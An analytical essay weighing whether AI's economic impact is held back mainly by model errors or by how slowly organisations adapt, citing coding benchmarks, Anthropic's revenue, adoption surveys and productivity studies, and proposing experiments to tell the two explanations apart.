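The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

A perfect score may be an unrealistic standard for judgements of this kind. In METR's study, real maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed. FrontierCode uses different tasks, so we can't use that figure to adjust Fable's score of 49.1%, but the score may be closer to human performance than it looks. FrontierCode is also too new to show whether progress is slowing.

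When results are easy to check, agents can take on much larger projects. By March they had written a web browser and a C compiler, which turns code into instructions a computer can run. Cotra notes that such jobs would take people weeks or months, although the agents' versions weren't perfect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is short for software engineering) predicts that fairly simple improvements in the software around the models will make them significantly more useful. If so, applications could keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving.

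### What revenue shows

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on a securities filing. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Those percentages imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so the quarterly increase also fell in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

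One quarter like this could have many causes, including an unusually good second quarter, but several more would suggest that demand was levelling off. The company also had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit the quarter before. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power, which a company with too few customers would have little reason to sign.

Revenue shows that customers want a product, but it is a poor measure of how often the product works. Suppose a company charges $2 per attempt for an agent that succeeds half the time, and a program tests each result. The customer pays an average of $4 per success. If the agent became perfectly reliable at the same price per attempt, the company would earn only $2 for the same work. Greater reliability can therefore lower revenue, at least until customers give the agent more work.

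Revenue can also grow because more firms use LLMs for the same few purposes. Programming already accounts for much of the revenue, which is consistent with the view that errors confine LLMs to easily checked work. Customers who pay month after month presumably benefit from LLMs, but showing whether the range of uses is growing would require a breakdown of revenue by type of work.

### Adoption and productivity

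Official statistics lag behind the technology. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses found that the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The survey does not distinguish between a firm that uses a chatbot for its advertisements and one that has rebuilt its business around agents.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average. The effects on their earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The study covers the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when few people had agents that could carry out long tasks.

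In an experiment in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools have improved greatly since then. In February 2026 Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy's view that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Many programmers say something similar, but the developers in METR's experiment were also confident that AI had sped them up, and they were wrong. Measurements with recent agents would be much better evidence than testimonials.

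Even a perfect coding tool may speed up a whole project only modestly. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's essay cited Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a product, an agent that writes it instantly shortens the release time by at most 30%. The remaining time goes to deciding what to build, reviewing the code and getting approval. Armstrong guessed that having LLMs write half of Google's code might raise its productivity by about 10%, but thought anything from −5% to 25% was possible.

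### Organisations as the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extend this kind of argument to society as a whole. They call advanced AI a transformative technology, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. They reject the view that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they described AI as "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are.

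Even with a model that never made mistakes, the insurer would need to connect it to decades of customer records, satisfy its regulator, rewrite its procedures and decide who answers to a customer whose claim is refused. This might take two or three years. The insurer's productivity would hardly change in that time, and an outsider might conclude that the model was no good.

This explanation overlaps with the one based on errors. The regulator may take so long because earlier models made mistakes, and some procedures exist only to catch such mistakes. But if organisations are the main bottleneck, useful applications will keep growing even if models stop improving, whereas if errors are the main bottleneck, that growth will end when models stop improving.

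### Data that would separate the explanations

The simplest test would be to follow firms that keep using the same version of a model. If they find more uses for it year after year, they are still learning how to organise work around it. If their use stays flat and then jumps when they switch to a better version, errors were holding them back.

Karpathy's account of programming fits the second pattern. Companies can't have reorganised in the two months after December 2025, but better models arrived around then. The game developer whom Willison quoted also found that Fable 5 could work with a high degree of autonomy but that Opus 5.5 wasn't quite good enough. The company and its procedures were the same in both cases, so the choice of model decided whether the method worked. Both accounts are about programmers, who can change their tools more easily than a hospital can.

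Researchers could also compare new firms with old ones in the same trade. A new insurer has no old computer systems or habits, so if organisation is the main problem, it should be able to automate far more work than an old one with the same model. If the model's errors are the problem, both firms should struggle to automate the same tasks. The comparison would have to allow for differences in customers, because a new firm may attract people who tolerate more mistakes.

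An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly divide several hundred firms into four groups. One would get a better model, another help reorganising its work, a third both, and the last neither. If the better model alone led to many new uses, errors were the main obstacle, whereas if reorganisation alone did, the main obstacle was how firms organised their work. If only the firms that got both made much progress, both obstacles mattered, and it would be largely pointless to argue about which mattered more.

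Firms could record why they reject or abandon an agent's work. This would help them distinguish wrong answers from other obstacles, such as the agent having no access to a file, though staff would have to record the reasons honestly.

Cotra's party predictions show why such records would help. In August she thought an agent had every ability it needed to organise a child's birthday party, but she couldn't find a case of one doing so. Setting up the agent might be more trouble than organising the party. For a wedding with 100 guests, she blamed poor reliability and judgement. The two cases look alike because nobody had handed either job to an agent, but a better model might change that only for the wedding.
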